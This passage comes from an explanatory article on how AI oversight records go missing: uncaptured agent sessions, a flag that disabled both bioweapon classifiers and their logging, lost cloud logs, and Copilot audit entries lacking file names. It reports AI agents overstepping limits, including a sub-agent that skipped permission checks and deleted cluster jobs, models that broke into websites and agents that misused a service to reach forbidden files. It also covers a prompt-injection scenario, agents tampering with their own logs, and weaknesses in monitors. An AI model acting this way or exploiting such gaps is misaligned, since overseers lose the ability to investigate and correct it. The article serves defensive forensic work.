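# Finding Missing Oversight Records in AI Systems Before an Incident

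## What oversight records are and why their absence goes unnoticed

An oversight record is any stored information that people need to establish later what an AI system did, who authorized it, and which checks ran. Action logs are the familiar kind, but approvals in a ticketing system and the verdicts of programs that screen actions also count. The people who depend on these records are often investigators, auditors or regulators, who seldom run the system day to day. Much of the current concern is about agents, which are AI models that act through tools, for example by running code, sending requests or changing files.

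Suppose an energy supplier lets an AI agent handle routine account work. In March, the agent changes the bank account into which the supplier pays one customer's refunds. In late April, the customer asks where a refund of 410 euros has gone. The customer database shows only that the agent's login made the change at 14:12. The customer may have asked for the change in a chat, or a clerk may have requested it. The agent may also have followed an instruction in a PDF attached to an email, or confused two customers. The transcript, the stored record of that run, would probably show what happened, but there isn't one. Nobody had noticed that it was missing. For six weeks, the supplier's dashboards had shown normal response times, few errors and no security alerts.

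### The records an investigator would look for

| Record | What it could settle in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Inputs and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Whether the request came from the customer, a clerk or the PDF |
| Reasoning text, where the model's provider supplies it | How the model interpreted the request |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Which account number the agent submitted and what the database returned |
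| Model and configuration version | Whether the agent was running on a new model or new settings that day |
| Identity and approval | On whose behalf the agent acted, and who authorised the change |
| Verdicts of monitors (programs or models that read agent activity and flag what looks dangerous or out of bounds) | Whether any check ran on this change, and its result |
| Human decisions | Whether a member of staff saw a warning and dismissed it |

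Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to compile a longer list for security incidents. It separates the tools an agent could use from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised during the incident. This distinction matters when looking for gaps because a permissions file can show that the supplier's agent may change bank details once a clerk approves, but only a record from the run can show whether a clerk approved this change.

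No law or standard yet settles what an AI agent's records must include. The EU AI Act requires logging throughout the life of high-risk systems, but as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, it prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, writes to an agent's memory, or delegation. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a final draft when Smith (2026) described it in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. For now, whoever builds or operates the agent largely decides what to record.

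### One record from event to review

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides log management into generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of logs. Adding the event at the start and review at the end helps with finding gaps, and gives seven stages: event, capture, transport, storage, retention, retrieval and review.

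The event in the refund case is a tool call, in which the agent sends the database a customer number and a new account number. To capture this event, code has to record the call, its arguments and its result. Developers often add that code for each tool separately, so a tool connected in a hurry may have none.

Some evidence can also be kept only if it is recorded as it is produced. The context window, all the text the model had when it chose its action, exists in assembled form only while the model handles the request. If nobody logs it then, it usually disappears with the request, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They rank AI evidence by how fast it decays. Accelerator chip memory decays fastest, followed by the context window, while model weights and training data last longest. Ordinary request logs fall in the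 middle, and the main constraint on using them is often whether they exist at all.

A forwarding program then carries the record from the agent's machine to a central store. The invented transcript disappears at this step because the PDF made it too long for the forwarder's size limit. The forwarder discarded the message, wrote a line about it to a local file that nobody reads, and moved on to the next one while the agent kept working.

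If the transcript had got through, the store might still have rejected it because the disk was full or a software update had changed the format of one field. Once records are stored, a retention rule deletes them on a schedule, which can easily be shorter than the time it takes anyone to ask a question. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analysed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and found a hard-coded rule that deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, although the assistant keeps its session transcripts for longer. The EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but lawmakers have deferred the obligations to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent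 in small steps and the victim recognises it late.

Retrieval failures are even harder to notice. A transcript may be stored under a session number when the investigator has only a customer's name and a date. At the review stage, a person or a monitor has to read the retrieved records. A system has a latent gap when people need a record that it does not make, keep or let them find, and nothing signals the problem.

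### Why nothing signals the loss

Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever it reads a record of an unauthorised change, and at no other time. It stays silent if no such change happened, and also if one happened but its record was lost in transport. Silence is certain in both cases, so a month without alerts doesn't change the odds between them. It only rules out an unauthorised change whose record reached the monitor.

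Missing records can make a dashboard look better. An error rate is the number of recorded errors divided by the number of recorded requests, so it falls if records go missing from the tool that fails most. Someone might notice the empty graph left by a total outage of the recording system, but partial loss looks like a small drop in usage.

The other reason is that ordinary work does not use the record. Customers would complain within the hour if the supplier's payment database broke, but if the transcript store broke, the agent would go on answering emails and paying refunds, because neither task requires last month's transcripts. Maintenance engineers have long known failures of this type, such as a standby pump that seized up months before anyone needed it. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report on complex equipment, lists only four types of scheduled maintenance task, and one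 of them is inspecting for failures that have already occurred but "were not evident to the operating crew". Oversight records seem to need the same scheduled checks, since otherwise no one would notice that a record was missing until an investigation needed it.

Standard security controls cover part of this. One control in NIST's catalogue, which CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces, requires an alert to named staff when the logging process fails. Such failures include software and hardware errors, faults in the capturing mechanism, and full storage. These are all faults in logging that somebody set up, so a tool that was never connected to the log would not trigger an alert. The neighbouring control, in FedRAMP's *Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*, requires staff to read audit records at set intervals for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. A reviewer can do this without checking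 whether any records are missing.

In *Log for Normal to Find Evil*, Barnhart, a forensic investigator at the security training organisation SANS, calls such stretches "dark periods". Barnhart lists several ordinary causes: nobody enabled logging, storage was too expensive or ran short, or a system went offline without proper coverage. Attackers also create dark periods on purpose by clearing logs or switching off auditing, and to defenders these can look the same as the ordinary ones. Barnhart recommends alerts that fire when data goes missing, as well as when it looks strange.

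Even an investigator who looks for a missing oversight record may be unable to tell whether the oversight happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent rewrote it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around a rule by retrying. Counting the phases in the log does not help, because a missing approval phase could mean either that no approval happened or that one happened and was not recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may have to write explicit markers when they enter and leave each phase, and they treat the measurement problem as open.

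### Completeness, integrity, coverage and fidelity

Oversight records are complete if every event that should have left a record did. They have integrity if nobody has changed them since the system wrote them. People confuse the two, partly because the tools for integrity are much better. In a hash-chained log, each entry carries a digest of the one before it, so altering any entry breaks the chain. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and only 900 reach such a log, the chain still verifies, even though the log is incomplete. A plain table of all 1,000 calls that any administrator can edit without trace is complete, but its integrity is unprotected.

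Nian and colleagues rank integrity protection from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures that an outsider can check. Stronger protection makes the surviving records more trustworthy, but it doesn't help if an event was never recorded.

Oversight records can fall short in coverage or fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions or workloads that leave any record, and fidelity is the share of needed detail that those records contain. If the supplier's agent uses ten tools equally often and logs every detail of nine but nothing of the tenth, its records have full fidelity but only 90 percent coverage. Nian and colleagues describe the opposite case, a log that records every database call but omits the query and the data returned. This log has full coverage of those calls, but too little detail for anyone to reconstruct what the agent learned.

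Low fidelity is the easier of the two to overlook because the log looks full, but it can still make an audit impossible. An auditor who checks a log against a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log lacks the information to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't check any rule about approvals, no matter how many events the log contains.

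### Forensic readiness, and what agents change

The idea of arranging evidence before an incident is a quarter of a century old. In *Forensic Readiness*, Tan (2001) coined the term for ordinary computer break-ins and gave it the objectives of maximising an organisation's ability to collect credible digital evidence and minimising the cost of forensics during a response. The cost argument came from a contest in which 13 participants analysed disk images of a machine that intruders had broken into. The intruders had spent about 2 hours on the machine, but identifying what they had done took an average of 40 billable hours, and the slowest participant took over 80. Tan estimated that a single good lead, such as the time of an alarm, could halve an 80-hour search.

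Much of Tan's advice still holds, such as sending logs to a separate machine, synchronising the clocks and deciding in advance how long to keep data. "What is not logged is lost," Tan wrote, while conceding that logging everything produces an unmanageable mess and that an opponent in court may use the logs against their owner. Tan also wanted the standard logging protocol of the day to include heartbeats, messages sent at fixed intervals whose absence reveals that a machine has stopped reporting. Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) turned the objectives into a planning procedure for businesses, which starts from the situations in which a firm would need evidence.

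Little of this has carried over to AI agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for recording what groups of agents do, says that forensic readiness "has not reached agentic systems". It adds that most designs assume an honest recorder, whereas an agent may be able to model the system that watches it, a difficulty that Tan's machines did not pose. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise expect that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs.

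The most obvious change is the volume of records. A conventional web server can log a request in one line. For an agent, Pustozerova and colleagues want the message history, all the reasoning tokens, as much of the context as possible at each step, everything the agent read or wrote, and any messages between agents. They also want a full copy of any memory the agent can edit. These records take up storage, and much of their content is personal data, which organisations must minimise under European privacy law. Someone will therefore trim the records for legitimate reasons, often without any particular investigation in mind.

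The lack of reproducibility matters more. When a conventional program leaves a poor log, an engineer can often run it again on the same input and see what it does. Gruber and Hilgert tried to hold every condition fixed and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. The same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a text file of periodic tasks. They trace the variation to random sampling in the model, small differences in the context that the software assembles, and outside services whose responses change. Configuration files and directory layouts stayed the same across runs, but the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's notes to itself varied. So if the supplier reran its agent on the March email, it would learn what the agent might have done. That is useful for finding a weakness but a poor basis for telling a customer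 what happened.

The evidence is also split among companies. The supplier in the refund case, as the operator, holds the prompts and any logs it kept. The firm that runs the database or payment tool knows what executed on its side. The model provider holds the weights and decides how much of the reasoning to release. Gruber and Hilgert note that for current flagship models, the provider usually releases a summary and encrypts the original, and that even the visible text may leave out what shaped the answer.

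Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar split in a hypothetical case where a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients to a fraudulent product. The adviser can use its own logs to rule out some causes, but only the provider can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator has the outputs and a reported version number, and then learns that the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version and settings behind it, which they describe as a missing capability.

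A split like this can hide a gap from everyone involved. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task. Each company could find every call it expected in its own log and still have no record of the handover.

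## How records go missing without any warning

In that example, the record of the handover was missing because no system had ever made one. Records can also go missing silently in three other ways, even when someone has arranged for them: a setting turns the recording off, a forwarding program fails to deliver the entry, or the entry arrives without a detail that an investigator needs. Records can also expire or become impossible to find, but only after the system has made and stored them.

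The type of gap determines which test would find it. An engineer can find a misconfigured log by checking its settings, but that check would miss a tool that nobody connected to a log.

### Never captured

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a case of its own in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started sub-agents to do parts of the work and, because of old instructions, used a setting that skips permission checks. Anthropic's monitors did not cover these sub-agents either. One of them deleted many jobs on the cluster, and staff learned of the agents only because of the deletion.

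Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but concedes that it cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. An investigator would most want to know whether the deletion was an accident, and a list of deleted jobs can't show that. It was also lucky that the sub-agent did something so conspicuous. If it had copied a sensitive file instead, the cluster would have looked the same as before.

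Agents widen this type of gap. If a company leaves one person out of its logs, and that person can start an agent that can start others, the company may also lose sight of dozens of agents that nobody has listed anywhere. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the permission bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on its sensitive clusters. OpenAI has also had workloads outside its monitoring.

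An action that nobody reviewed may still have been recorded. Anthropic monitors only samples of most internal traffic, covering 25 percent of potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of other programmatic traffic that shows signs of tool use. Staff then read about 50 of the most worrying runs each week. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that some non-coding use is exempt from monitoring, although Anthropic logs most of it.

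If a log exists, someone can still review it later. thezvi points to three incidents in which Claude models broke into real websites during an evaluation. Anthropic missed them at the time and found them only in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. No such review is possible for the agents on the cluster.

### Switched off

Anthropic's most instructive failure involved its human feedback platforms, where workers at outside vendors converse with the company's models and judge the answers. Those judgements are used in training. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons and stop the answer if they detect it. Reviewers also use the classifiers' results to find people who repeatedly seek such help.

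The classifiers on the feedback platforms blocked nothing from May 2025 until April 2026 because of a flag, a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The same flag turned off both the blocking and the logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that traffic the classifiers should have caught "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

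About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of rating a fixed set of answers. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic says many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less well-resourced attackers it plans for.

#### Why nobody saw it

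An alert on a sudden drop in verdicts would not have helped. The flag was on from the day the safeguards arrived, so the count of verdicts from these platforms was always zero, and any automatic baseline would have been set at zero.

A person who knew the platforms might have been suspicious, because month after month of zero verdicts was implausible when some of the workers were red-teamers, people whose job is to try to get harmful answers out of a model. When Anthropic later searched the old conversations, it found 1,197 that looked high-risk, more than 100 a month, though the original classifiers might have caught more or fewer.

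The shared flag also removed the protection of having two separate mechanisms. Suppose one configuration mistake disables blocking on 1 percent of platforms and another disables logging on 1 percent. If the mistakes are independent, both mechanisms fail together on one platform in 10,000. If a single flag controls both and is misconfigured at the same 1 percent rate, they fail together on one platform in 100, and logging is off whenever blocking is.

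Anthropic's own risk assessment also missed the gap. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), published nine months into the gap, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, but tens of thousands of contractors were in practice exempt without that vetting. Anthropic now writes that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating for that period to low.

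The Next Web and thezvi describe the gap but don't say how Anthropic discovered it. One possible trigger is a tip from outside the company in April 2026, the month the gap closed. The tip led Anthropic to confirm that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. Investigating the stolen key could easily have revealed the missing classifiers, but neither account connects the two.

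#### What the transcripts made possible

The flag stopped the recording of verdicts, but Anthropic had kept the conversations. It could therefore produce the missing verdicts later by running another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, on everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months.

Of the 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 marked as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

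This is much better evidence than Anthropic has about the agents on its cluster, but it depended on how long the company had kept the transcripts. The company is now introducing a 30-day retention period for customers of its most capable models. If it had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, a review in April 2026 could have covered only about the last of the eleven months.

However, the review has a weakness in that it treated red-teaming as an innocent explanation for harmful questions. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person would have asked about weapons as part of the job, and the answers would now be among the 378 transcripts that the review set aside, of which staff read a small sample. The result also depends on how often Sonnet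 5 misses harmful requests, particularly when someone has split one into harmless-looking parts.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi doubts this argument in general, since a short conversation could matter a great deal to someone who is stuck on one step and may need only one good answer. The transcripts show how long people talked, but they can't settle which view of weapons development is right.

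#### Why one gap suggests others

Anthropic concluded that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A rough calculation supports this. If such gaps arise *r* times a year and each stays open for *T* years, an average of *r* × *T* are open at any moment. Finding one gap provides little evidence about *r* but some about *T*. If two gaps arise each year and staff find each within a week, the average number open is about 0.04. If each lasts eleven months, the average is about 1.8. One case is a weak basis for estimating *T*, but before April 2026 Anthropic had even less reason to assume it would find such gaps quickly.

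The August report describes other, similar failures. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that misconfigured filters, meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, had removed none of them for several generations of models. Nobody noticed until staff investigated the odd behaviour of a recent model. A filter that removes nothing produces no errors, and neither does a classifier log that receives nothing. Anthropic also describes a recurring fault in which a model's private reasoning leaked into the scoring of its training runs. More than once, the company thought it had removed almost every source of the leak, and then found more.

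People or models might also turn off recording on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, and withholds the details from the public version of its report. When it asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these methods. That is mildly reassuring about what the models know, but would be less so if a model had a reason to keep quiet. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. thezvi argues that turning off a monitor should at least set off a loud alarm, which did not happen on the feedback platforms.

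### Lost in transit

In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs that its cloud customers rely on. In its preliminary post-incident review, the company dated the loss from 2 to 19 September, though some services had problems until 3 October. The incomplete records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and events being sent to Sentinel, a product customers use to look for attacks.

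Microsoft introduced the fault while trying to fix a limit in the logging service. The fix changed its log collectors, the programs that gather log data on its servers and upload it. A collector could now jam if it was repeatedly told to switch to a new upload address while an upload was still running. The parts of the program that did the uploading then waited for one another indefinitely.

The rest of the collector kept gathering events and writing them to a cache on the local machine. A restart would clear the jam and send the cached events onward. But the cache had a fixed size, and when it was full the collector overwrote the oldest entries, which a later restart could not recover.

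Microsoft noticed the fault itself, but only some days after introducing it. Customers learned of it from the company's notices, which Business Insider reported in early October. Customers had little chance of noticing sooner, because only some of the records were lost and Sentinel's alert rules can't fire on events that never reach them.

This affects the records that an AI investigation would use, even though it was not an AI failure. If the energy supplier's agent signs in through a cloud identity service, the sign-in log may be the only independent evidence of which login changed the refund account. The supplier could lose that evidence on a machine it doesn't own, even if it had configured everything correctly.

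A collector will look healthy while it delivers nothing if its heartbeat comes from a part of the program that still works. To catch this fault, the heartbeat has to travel through the same upload queue as the records. Even then, the heartbeat would not reveal a forwarder that delivers short messages and discards long ones, like the one that lost the supplier's transcript. Forwarders can also drop records under heavy load, which a test under light load would not show.

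### Stored without the needed detail

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can answer questions from a company's own documents. It writes an audit-log entry for each interaction, and the entry should list the files that Copilot used. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log did not show that Copilot had accessed the file.

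Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, then made it public on 19 August 2025 in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, two days after the company completed a fix. Microsoft had told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Another outside researcher, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, had described the same weakness about a year earlier, so the omission probably lasted at least a year.

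Counting log entries could not have exposed this flaw in Copilot's logging, because each conversation still had an entry. The entry lacked only the name of the file, and only when the user phrased the request in a certain way. An employee leaving for a competitor could have used that phrasing deliberately to hide which confidential plans they had read, but an innocent user might also have triggered the flaw by asking for a summary without links. The fix did not correct existing entries, so a customer who never heard of the flaw might still read an old log as proof that nobody had used Copilot to open a particular file.

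In that case, Microsoft meant the log to contain the detail, but often the detail is missing by design. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how software reports its own activity, and many tools for building agents support it. Under its late 2025 conventions for generative AI, instrumentation should not record the system prompt, the user's messages or the model's answers unless the developer opts in. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls was also optional. Without this content, a trace still shows which model ran, how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) it used, how long each step took, and whether there was an error.

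This default makes sense because messages can contain medical details or passwords, they take up a lot of space, and engineers who look at traces to fix slow software don't need to read them. As a compromise, the conventions also let developers keep the content in a separate store with tighter access and put only a reference to it in the trace.

Records can go missing when someone treats a default trace as an oversight record. In the refund case, the trace could show that the agent called the database tool at 14:12 and that the call succeeded. It would not contain the new account number, the text of the PDF or the customer's message. No error message would report the gap, because nothing would have failed. To find it, someone has to compare the trace with the questions people may later need to answer from it.

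An operator who opts in to everything can still store less than the model produced. Anthropic rewrites some of its models' output before customers receive it, to make the models harder to copy. With Fable 5, according to ai.rud.is, a smaller model paraphrases passages of 50 to 500 tokens that appear between tool calls. These passages often explain what the agent is about to do. A customer who saves every word they receive will therefore have only a shortened version of some of what the model wrote. Because the paraphrase is fluent, a reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, as they might with an empty field.

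### Tests that could have exposed each loss

A fairly simple test could have revealed each of these gaps. Several such tests use a planted test event, a harmless, labelled action that someone performs to see whether its record arrives. The event tests only the path it takes, so one sent through Anthropic's public service would have passed while the feedback platforms recorded nothing. Similarly, an ordinary request to Copilot would have produced a perfect log entry despite the gap in its logging.

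| Type of loss and case | Why no alarm sounded | Early test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Never captured: Anthropic's agents on a sensitive cluster | The monitors had no record of the employee's agents, so there was nothing for them to flag | Compare the agent processes running on the cluster with the sessions in the log |
| Switched off: Anthropic's human feedback platforms | One flag disabled both the blocking and its record, and the count of verdicts had been zero from the start | On every platform, send a harmless message that the classifier is set to catch, and check for both the block and the record |
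| Lost in transit: Microsoft's cloud security logs | The collectors kept gathering events, and the partial loss looked like lower activity | Number the records at the source and look for missing numbers at the destination, or send a heartbeat through the same upload queue |
| Stored without the needed detail: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Every conversation had an entry, and the file name was missing only after certain requests | Ask for summaries of a planted document in many different ways, and check that each entry names it |
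| Stored without the needed detail: OpenTelemetry's default | The software was working as intended, and the traces looked full | Pick one real run and try to work out from its trace what the agent read, what it changed and who asked for it |

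## Deciding what must be recorded and finding where it is not

Before running these tests, testers have to decide which records should exist. A planted message can reveal that a classifier's verdict never arrived only if the tester expected a verdict from that platform. An organisation therefore needs a list of the records an investigator would ask for and a list of every place where a model can act. Copying the first list from what the logging software already collects, or writing the second from memory, leaves existing gaps undetected.

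### From questions to records

One way to identify which records matter is to take a question an investigator would ask, write down the rival answers, and look for a record that would differ between them. In the refund case, the database entry would look the same whether the agent acted on a customer's request, followed an instruction in the PDF or confused two customers. The tool call would too, except that a mix-up might show as a customer number that doesn't match the conversation. To tell a customer's request from an instruction in the PDF, the supplier needs the full text the model received, with labels showing where each part came from. A note from the agent that the customer had asked for the change would not help, because an agent misled by the PDF might write the same note.

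The question also determines how long to keep the record, in this case at least six weeks. For each question, the supplier should write down which record would settle it, which fields that record needs, which company holds it, and how long it might be before anyone asks.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give investigators a broader set of causes to consider. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where accident investigators trace the chain of causes that led to the last mistake. For an AI agent, the chain can begin with system factors, such as flawed training data or a fault in the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). It can also include contextual factors, such as an unclear task, an unavailable tool or a malicious web page. The chain ends in what they call a cognitive error, in which the agent overlooks an input, misunderstands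 it, chooses badly or carries out the action wrongly. They use the term to sort observable failures and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

They then match these causes to three types of information:

| Information | What developers and operators should keep | Causes it can help identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters; reasoning text; timestamps and identifiers | All three kinds, though a user's prompt or a retrieved web page mainly reveals context |
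| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, settings, and a log of changes to training and scaffolding; for severe incidents, a way for investigators to run the same version | Mainly system factors |
| Tool information | Tool version, what the tool allowed, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Contextual factors |

It is easy to forget to record the state of a tool before the agent used it. If the supplier's log contains only the new account number, staff can see where the refund went but not which account to restore. Activity logs don't always contain such details. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose screenshots may not show that someone agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

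Keeping everything would conflict with privacy, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what a developer retains in case investigators ask for it. The report can contain redacted logs. The developer keeps the complete logs for a default period and extends it if an investigation needs them. Ezell and colleagues suggest a longer initial period for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, which would suit an agent that can change bank details. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

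They apply the list to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened, but they don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. These explanations call for different repairs. To determine which is correct, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, and the change log for Copilot's defences.

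Even a complete record of a model's reasoning text might not show why it acted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, including work at Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always reflect its motivations or goals. METR would therefore like outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would require keeping old model versions and training data as well.

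Ezell and colleagues derived their list from accident research and did not test it on a set of real investigations. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some practical support in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, where they found that answering different questions requires different parts of a log. An evaluator may need only an agent's actions to learn what it can do, but investigating suspected cheating also requires the full instructions, because these define what counts as cheating. The instructions can be hard to reassemble, since the test, the scaffolding and the model provider may each contribute a part.

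Kirgis and colleagues tested this on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They gave two judging models the full prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer for each task, then checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, including nine in which the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' average score for succeeding five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. A log containing only the agents' actions would have made those nine cases look like mistakes by the agents.

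### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Once an organisation knows which actions and fields it needs, it can measure what share of them it records. Nian and colleagues define two fractions, coverage and fidelity. They start from the set of relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. An action is covered if at least one field about it survives in the record.

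Action Coverage Rate (ACR) = number of covered actions ÷ number of relevant actions

Record Fidelity (RF) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ (needed fields recorded for action *i* ÷ needed fields for action *i*)

Here, *n* is the number of covered actions, and the sum is over those actions only. The needed fields for an action are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct what it did to the outside world.

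Suppose the supplier's agent takes 1,000 relevant actions in a week, and each needs a record with six fields: tool, time, arguments, result, the person the agent acted for, and approval. Of these actions, 980 leave a record, so ACR is 0.98. An old connector handled 900 of the 980 and stores only the tool and the time. A newer one handled the other 80 and stores all six fields. RF is therefore (900 × 2/6 + 80 × 1) ÷ 980, or about 0.39. A dashboard that counts log entries would show 98 percent coverage, even though most entries lack the arguments, the result, the person and the approval.

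An average can also improve without helping the investigator. Suppose ten of the 900 poorly recorded actions were changes to bank details and the rest were routine look-ups. If the supplier moves all 890 look-ups to the newer connector, RF rises to 0.99, but nobody can explain any of the ten changes. It makes more sense to calculate both fractions separately for each type of action, starting with those that can do the most harm. Nian and colleagues also define a measure of the share of an organisation's rules that an auditor can check from the record. This measure would expose the problem, because an auditor still couldn't check a rule that a clerk must approve changes to bank details.

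The count of relevant actions is the hardest number to obtain. It has to come from a source other than the log, such as the database that received the agent's calls. If the supplier takes it from the log, every action counted is already covered, and ACR is always 1. ACR is also 1 by convention when no relevant actions took place, so a platform that records nothing could get a perfect score from anyone who assumed that nothing had happened there.

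Nian and colleagues do not report ACR or RF for any real system, so their work doesn't yet establish what value is typical or good enough. They did scan six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 64 percent of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat these findings as indirect evidence of poor auditability, but a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it perfectly. Such scans also raise many false alarms. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

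They also timed a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of calls. Since a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, this delay is not a good reason to leave tool calls unrecorded.

Nian and colleagues had less success in making up for missing records afterwards. Their method plants statistical signals in the text each agent writes so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. When they removed all the agents' names, the method identified the right agent 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent at best for other methods. Someone also has to set up the signals in advance, which is no easier than remembering to turn on a log. The researchers built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that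 independent replication would strengthen their case.

### Drawing a coverage map

A coverage map is a table with a row for every workload in which a model has tools, and a column for every record and monitor that the investigator's questions require. For an invented AI developer, it might begin like this:

| Workload | Transcript | Record kept by the tool | Who or what acted | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
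| Customer products | 30 days; nothing for some customers | Yes | Customer account | Blocks and reports |
| Internal coding | One year | Yes | Staff login | Reads reasoning and actions |
| Training | Samples only | Unknown | One login for all runs | None |
| Evaluations | Complete | Network log only | One login for all runs | None; safety filters off on purpose |
| Contractor platforms | One year | Yes | Vendor's login | Same as customer products |
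| Outside partners | Partner has it | Partner has it | Partner's login | Unknown |

Each entry should give more detail than yes or no: where the record ends up, when it expires, and who would have to produce it. An entry of "none" should include who accepted the gap and why. "Unknown" is often more worrying than "none" because nobody has accepted the risk. For the partner's row, the developer should find out whether its contract gives it any right to see the records.

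A row is too broad if two workloads inside it leave different records or have different powers. In OpenAI's training runs in May 2026, for example, one experiment gave its agent no permitted route to the internet, while another gave its agents access through a controlled web cache. A single row for training would have hidden this difference, and agents in both experiments misused an internal service to look for files they could not reach. It makes sense to split a row whenever the logging code, network access or login differs, and to leave it whole otherwise, since a map with thousands of rows would soon be out of date.

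### The evaluations row at OpenAI

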